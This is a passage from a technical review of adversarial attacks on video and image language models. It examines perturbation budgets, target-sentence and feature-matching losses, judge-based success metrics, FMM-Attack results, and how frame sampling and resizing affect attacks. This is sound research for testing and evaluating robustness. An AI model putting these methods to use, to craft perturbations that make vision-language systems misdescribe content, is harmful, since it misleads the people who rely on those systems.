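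Measures for still images can also exaggerate how visible a one-frame change is, since viewers in Hwang and colleagues' study noticed such changes less often in moving clips. A limit based on viewers' judgements of still images would probably be too strict for one-frame changes and too lenient for flicker.

A limit for video should therefore come from people watching video. Hwang and colleagues' test and the user survey in *LocalStyleFool* used moving clips, but they compared kinds of perturbation and don't establish the SSIM or LPIPS value at which a change becomes visible. Zhang and colleagues and Mu and colleagues present example frames as evidence that their changes are hard to see, and Mu and colleagues also provide demonstration videos. A viewer test like Laidlaw and colleagues', with clips at normal speed instead of images, could establish that value. It would need to include perturbations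 that flicker, that stay constant and that affect a single frame, because a measure might rank visibility well within one of these types but not across them.

### The case for keeping norms

Norm bounds are easier to interpret and check than perceptual measures. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 is unambiguous once the scale is clear, and checking it takes one subtraction per value. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, for example, describes a search that keeps every step within 8/255, saves the result as an 8-bit image and then verifies it. The meaning of an LPIPS limit of 0.5, by contrast, depends on the network, its training and whether the features have learned weights. If the classifier under attack also supplies the LPIPS features, the same limit means different things for different classifiers.

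Norms also make proofs easier. A perturbation of l2 size r can change the l2 distance between any two images by at most r, so Ghildyal and Liu's attacks on l2 could succeed only when the two distorted versions were almost equally far from the reference. LPIPS has no comparable guarantee, since a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the features. Exact projections and certified radii for norms also depend on such simple geometry.

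Moreover, a robustness test may not need invisible changes at all. Borji argues that a system should be robust whether or not people can see the perturbation. A self-driving car should read an altered traffic sign correctly even if the alteration is obvious, and a system that checks millions of faces has nobody watching each image. He proposes to define an adversarial example by two conditions:

$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne g(x)$$

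where f is the model's label and g is the true label, which may come from human experts. Visible noise, rotation, blur and changes in lighting all count, as long as the true label stays the same.

On this view, the budget only has to preserve the correct answer, a weaker requirement than invisibility. A change of 8 grey levels may be visible in a clear sky, but it is very unlikely to turn footage of juggling into footage of a bench press. However, Borji notes that images from two categories can sometimes be very close in a norm, and a question about a small detail may depend on only a few pixels. The defence also doesn't show that a change must be small in the norm to preserve the answer, so a model that passes a norm-bounded test may still fail on a clip shifted by one pixel.

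Borji's definition covers those cases but is harder to apply. A program can check a norm at every step of a search, whereas checking g(x′) = g(x) requires a person, or another model that could be wrong.

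## Video language models: text as the desired output, and frames the model skips

Many different sentences can answer a question correctly, so the search for a perturbation needs a different objective for a video language model than for a classifier, and a person or another model has to judge the answers.

### The likelihood of a target sentence

For a targeted search, a researcher can choose a target sentence y\* = (y\*₁, …, y\*_K) and raise the probability that the model writes it in reply to a question Q. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, which tests the open model Qwen3-VL, defines the loss as

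$$\ell(X') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln P\big(y^*_k \mid y^*_{<k},\,X',\,Q\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy averaged over the K target tokens. To calculate each probability, the program feeds the model the earlier target tokens, even if the model would have generated different ones. This technique, called teacher forcing, gives all K probabilities in one forward pass. A three-token target with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.34.

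A low loss doesn't guarantee the model will write the target. Qwen3-VL always chose the most probable token in this study, so the target token had to rank first at every position. Suppose the target's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4, and another token has a probability of 0.6 in the third position. The loss is 0.31, but the model writes the other token. If all three target tokens have a probability of 0.6, the loss is higher, at 0.51, yet the model writes the whole target. The search therefore checked the ranking before each step and stopped once every target token ranked first. Continuing made the model's language worse.

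An untargeted search could instead lower the probability of a reference answer such as "a man is juggling", but the model may then write "someone is throwing balls in the air", which is also correct.

The likelihood objective also ties the perturbation to one question. In the tests on still images, the search aimed to make the model answer a question about the main object in the picture with a short target label, such as "dog". At a budget of 4/255, the perturbations worked well on that question and on a yes-or-no question about the target. They worked much less well when the model had to describe the image in a sentence, and the model often still confirmed that the original object was there. Only about 24 per cent of the images met all the criteria for success, and raising the budget to 16/255 hardly changed that.

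### Distance between internal features

Other objectives ignore the answer and compare the numbers that the model computes along the way. Let φ(X) be the features of a video at some stage inside the model, arranged as a list of n numbers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FMM-Attack*, measure the distance between two videos as

$$D(X, X') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(X)-\phi_i(X')\big)^2$$

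An untargeted search increases the distance from the clean video's features, so it requires no correct answer. A targeted search reduces the distance to the features of a chosen second video. Li and colleagues measured this distance at the output of the visual encoder and at the last hidden layer of the language model, and found that using both did more damage than using either alone.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* compares visual tokens by angle instead. If φᵢ(X) is the i-th token and X_t is the target video, its loss is

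$$\ell(X') = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi_i(X'),\,\phi_i(X_t)\big)$$

where N is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two tokens point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each token corresponds to a fixed region of the picture, so the search tries to make every region resemble the same region of the target. No question appears in the formula. On still images, this objective succeeded in 38.2 per cent of cases at 4/255 and in 72 per cent at 16/255, far more often than the likelihood objective did.

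Matching features is still only a substitute for matching the answer. Qwen3-VL passes four sets of visual tokens to its language model. Matching all four gave the main result of 38.2 per cent, but matching only three gave 50.1 per cent at the same budget, so the main result is not the worst case even among the searches in the same study. The fourth set may have used up part of a small budget without affecting the answer much.

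Removing the original content and adding the target are also separate tasks. The study adapted an older method, PA-Attack, which compares features at an earlier stage of the encoder. When this attack perturbed videos within a bound of 16/255, the model said the original subject was absent in 74.2 per cent of cases but named the target in only 3.9 per cent.

### How the scoring affects the success rate

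In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four video language models on MSVD-QA, a collection of questions about short clips. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to check whether each answer matched the reference answer. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into an incorrect one.

This success rate counts only answers that change from right to wrong. Perturbations computed on one model with FMM-Attack had a success rate of 16.3 per cent on another, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, but that model's accuracy rose from 48.95 to 50.38 per cent. It lost about 8 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly and gained about 9 on the others. On Video-LLaMA, the success rate was 21.5 per cent, but accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. A success rate of around 20 per cent may therefore reflect answers that change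 easily, or an inconsistent judge, as much as the attack. Random noise of the same size would make a useful comparison.

Where a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the threshold matters as well. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, studied targeted changes to still images. A model described the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. These are the success rates for GPT-5.4 at the same budget of 16/255:

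| Similarity required for success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 75.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 44.5% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 3.8% |

The usual threshold is 0.5, but nothing about the images changes between the rows.

With a lenient threshold, descriptions that have little to do with the target can also count as successes. At a threshold of 0.3, four older attacks succeeded in at most 11 per cent of cases on eleven of the models, but in 54 to 68 per cent on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma may be unusually easy to mislead, or the judge may rate its descriptions as similar to almost anything. Scores for unaltered images would help distinguish these explanations.

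*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* uses a stricter test. In answers to separate questions, the model must name the target, confirm that it is present and deny that the original subject is present. On videos perturbed within a bound of 1/255, the model confirmed the target in 70.3 per cent of cases, but only 35.9 per cent met all the conditions. Some of the confirmations may not be due to the perturbation, since the model also confirmed the target in 16.4 per cent of PA-Attack's videos at the same bound, and none of those met all the conditions.

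In many of the failures, the model's output mixed the two videos. In one example, the goal was to make the model describe a film scene as someone peeling potatoes. The model described someone peeling an object with a knife, but in the outdoor setting of the original film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video. A strict test counts this as a failure, although the answer is wrong for the original video too. The study used only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score the answers and did not check its scores against human judgements.

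### FMM-Attack and what it changed

Li and colleagues describe FMM-Attack, from March 2024, as the first attack designed for video language models. Like Wei and colleagues' work on classifiers, it uses an l2,1 penalty to discourage large changes to many frames, and it also limits the change in any value to 16 grey levels. A mask can restrict the changes to the frames with the most movement, which the method finds from optical flow.

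The average change is therefore an outcome of the search, and it was 8 grey levels for the model Video-ChatGPT. The main comparison used questions about ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged whether the answers were correct:

| Input to Video-ChatGPT | Mean change, grey levels | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 as judge | Accuracy, GPT-4 as judge |
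|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Random noise | 8 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Black video | 100 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| White video | 148 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| FMM-Attack | 8 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Random noise of the same average size made little difference, so the pattern of the perturbation matters, as it did for classifiers. Given a black video, the model still answered 30 per cent of the questions correctly, as judged by GPT-3.5, presumably by guessing from the wording. An attack that only removed the picture would therefore be expected to lower accuracy from 50 to 30 per cent. FMM-Attack lowered it further, to 20 per cent, partly because it sometimes made the model write nonsense, such as a long string of sixes.

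In an untargeted test, an attack counts as successful even if the model outputs nonsense, which any reader would notice. A coherent description of a different video would be much harder to recognise as wrong.

The test sets may have been small. All the accuracies and ratings for MSVD-QA are multiples of 0.02, which would fit a test with only 50 questions. An accuracy near 0.5 would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. On ActivityNet, random noise raised the accuracy of another model, VideoChat, from 0.35 to 0.47 according to GPT-3.5, probably because of chance or inconsistent judging. These are less likely to explain the largest effects, such as FMM-Attack reducing VideoChat's accuracy to 0.06 with an average change of only 2 grey levels.

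In their conclusion, Li and colleagues describe imperceptible perturbations on less than 20 per cent of the frames, but the results in the table above come from changing all of them. The attack was much weaker when 80 per cent of the frames were left clean. GPT-3.5 also rated the answers from 1 to 5, averaging 3.20 for clean videos and 1.64 when every frame changed. When a fifth of the frames changed, the average was 2.75 for the frames with the most movement, 2.76 for consecutive frames and 2.78 for random ones. GPT-4's averages for the same three choices were 1.54, 1.99 and 1.58. By both sets of ratings, choosing frames by movement was hardly better than choosing them at random.

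Li and colleagues also report automatic measures of similarity between the answers and the reference answers, and these can disagree. The paper has two sets of results for the full attack on ActivityNet, probably from different settings, with identical scores for the clean videos. The CLIP score, which compares meanings, fell from 0.78 to 0.62 in the first set and to 0.65 in the second. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, fell from 0.20 to 0.13 in the first set and to 0.02 in the second. The attack in the first set was therefore slightly more damaging by the CLIP score but much less damaging by BLEU, so the ranking of the two depends on the measure.

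### Success at different budgets

The table gives success rates at different l-infinity budgets. A dash marks a missing figure:

| Budget | Huang and colleagues: video | Yuan and colleagues: images | *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*: images | *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | – | – | almost none | 35.9% |
| 2/255 | 18.2% | – | 8.7% | 63.3% |
| 4/255 | 25.6% | 4.0% | 38.2% | – |
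| 8/255 | 40.7% | 28.3% | 64.4% | – |
| 16/255 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 72% | – |
| 32/255 | 69.8% | 80.0% | – | – |

Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations on BLIP-2, a model for still images, and tested them on video language models whose parameters the search never used. The figures are averages over four models, whose results differed a lot. At a budget of 2 grey levels, the success rate was 8.1 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 26.1 per cent for Video-LLaMA. The Video-LLaMA rate is not far above the 21.5 per cent recorded when that model's accuracy was almost unchanged, so the top of this column may be a poor measure of robustness. The larger budgets clearly had an effect. At 16 grey levels, Video-LLaMA's accuracy fell from 53.8 to 17.1 per cent.

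Success kept rising up to 32 grey levels, the largest budget tested. The main experiments used 16 to balance success against the look of the video, and because earlier work on video often used it. The curve gives no reason to prefer 16 to any other budget, and even a budget of 8 may be visible on plain areas. The headline success rate of 58 per cent therefore depends on a convention, and at a stricter budget of 8 it would have been 41 per cent.

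Yuan and colleagues' figures are averages for three closed models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 pairs of images. They show that testing at only one budget can be misleading. The models look almost completely robust at 4/255, but the same method succeeds in most cases at 16/255. The low figure measures only what this method could do without access to the models, and another search might succeed more often at the same budget.

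*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, from September 2026, argues that video language models appeared robust at budgets of up to 4/255 because earlier attacks were limited. Its search had white-box access, and its perturbations didn't have to work on other models or survive compression. Earlier budgets often had to allow for those requirements.

The evidence supports the claim for Qwen3-VL. At 1/255, each pixel value can change by at most one grey level, yet 46 of the 128 test videos met the strict test. Image attacks also worked on a related model, Qwen2.5-VL, with a success rate of 33.0 per cent at 4/255. But all the video results come from Qwen3-VL, and the search did not converge for a third model, LLaVA-1.5, within the 500 steps allowed.

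Video seems much easier to alter than still images, but the images and videos came from different datasets, so the comparison is imperfect. The number of frames doesn't explain the gap. When the model read 4, 10 or 20 frames of each video, the success rate at a bound of 2/255 stayed between 55.5 and 63.3 per cent. Two of the settings selected the same four frames and still gave different results, 57.8 and 55.5 per cent, so differences of a few points mean little.

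### Frames that the model never reads

A video language model usually processes only a small sample of a long video's frames, so a perturbation's size in the stored file differs from its size in the sampled frames.

Take a video with 80 frames at 224 by 224 pixels, and a model that reads 8 of them. Suppose that every value in an altered frame changes by 8 grey levels. On the 0 to 1 scale, the sizes are:

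| Frames altered | l-infinity, stored | l2, stored | l2,1, stored | l-infinity, read | l2, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 0.031 | 108.9 | 974 | 0.031 | 34.4 |
| The 8 that the model reads | 0.031 | 34.4 | 97 | 0.031 | 34.4 |
| The other 72 | 0.031 | 103.3 | 876 | 0 | 0 |

The model receives the same input in the first two cases, but the l2 size of the stored perturbation differs by a factor of 3.2 and the l2,1 size by a factor of 10. In the last case, the file has changed almost as much as in the first, but the model's input is unchanged. Only the l-infinity norm is the same in all three stored files, so it can't be used to tell whether a perturbation reaches the model.

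An l2 budget of 34.4 on the stored file allows a change of 8 grey levels if the search alters only the 8 frames that the model reads, but only 2.5 levels if it spreads the change evenly over all 80. A white-box search that includes the sampling step automatically alters only those 8 frames, because the gradient is zero in every frame that the model skips. A report could then truthfully say that 90 per cent of the frames were clean, even though every frame the model read had been altered.

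The opposite happens when the altered frames and the sampled frames don't match. If a search ignores the sampling and alters 16 of the 80 frames, the model reads 1.6 altered frames on average and has a 15 per cent chance of reading none.

Huang and colleagues measured this effect with FMM-Attack on Video-LLaMA, which read at most 8 frames per video. They varied the share of frames that the method altered. The third column gives the number to expect if the method had picked frames at random:

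| Share of frames altered | Altered frames among those read | Expected from a random choice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.8 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 2.4 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 4.0 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 5.6 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 7.2 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 8.0 | 64.1% |

The model sampled the frames with the most movement only slightly more often than expected by chance. This could help explain why the choice of frames mattered so little in Li and colleagues' results. A sparse perturbation can therefore have a low success rate because the model skips the perturbed frames, not because it is robust to the perturbation.

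The perturbations in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* work only if the model samples frames at the rate used in the search, so the study's success rates apply to a model combined with a particular sampling rule. Each video had 150 frames. At one frame per second the model received frames 0, 50, 99 and 149, and at four frames per second it received 20 evenly spaced frames. If a video were altered for the slower rate, only the first and last of the 20 frames sampled at the faster rate would be altered.

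Even when every frame is altered, the strength of an attack can depend on how many frames the model reads. Li and colleagues altered whole videos and had the model read a random sample of the frames. The attack was generally weaker when the model read fewer frames, perhaps because the search had optimised all the frames to work together. However, it was more effective when the model read 20 per cent of the frames than when it read 40 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute to random variation.

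Changes that affect which content a model samples, and not only the pixel values it reads, fall outside a norm bound.

### Resizing and pooling

Most models also resize the frames they read. For example, a program might halve the height and width of a frame by averaging each block of four pixels. Raising all four values in a block by 8 grey levels raises the average by 8, but raising two by 8 and lowering the other two by 8 leaves the average unchanged, so the perturbation vanishes. Both perturbations have the same size in the stored video under every ℓp norm.

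Resizing by simple averaging can't increase the l-infinity size of a perturbation, but some other methods can. Bicubic resizing, a common method, gives some neighbouring pixels a negative weight. Along one row, a new value halfway between two pixels might be a weighted sum of the four nearest values, with weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Changes of −8, 8, 8 and −8 grey levels would then combine into a change of 10, so a stored video within a budget of 8 could exceed it after resizing. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* avoids the problem by storing its images and videos at the model's input size and without lossy compression.

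Yuan and colleagues' results suggest how much such processing can matter. When they blurred their altered images slightly before testing them, the average success rate for the three closed models fell from 60 to 18 per cent. The blur leaves a uniform change of 8 grey levels intact but reduces a fine chequerboard of +8 and −8 to about 2.6. With JPEG compression instead, the success rate was 61 per cent. A search that took the blur into account might recover some of the lost success.

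Pooling combines features from different places or times. In Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers a 32 by 32 block of pixels in two sampled frames, or 6,144 values. Video-ChatGPT averages features over time. When a model averages eight frames, a perturbation that shifts one frame's features by a shifts the average by a/8. If all eight shift by a in the same direction, the average also shifts by a, but if they shift in unrelated directions, it typically shifts by only about 0.35a. A search that computes gradients through the pooling step can align the shifts, while one that treats each frame separately may not.

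No pixel norm measures this alignment. Two perturbations can be the same size in every frame the model reads, yet one can move the averaged features almost three times as far as the other.
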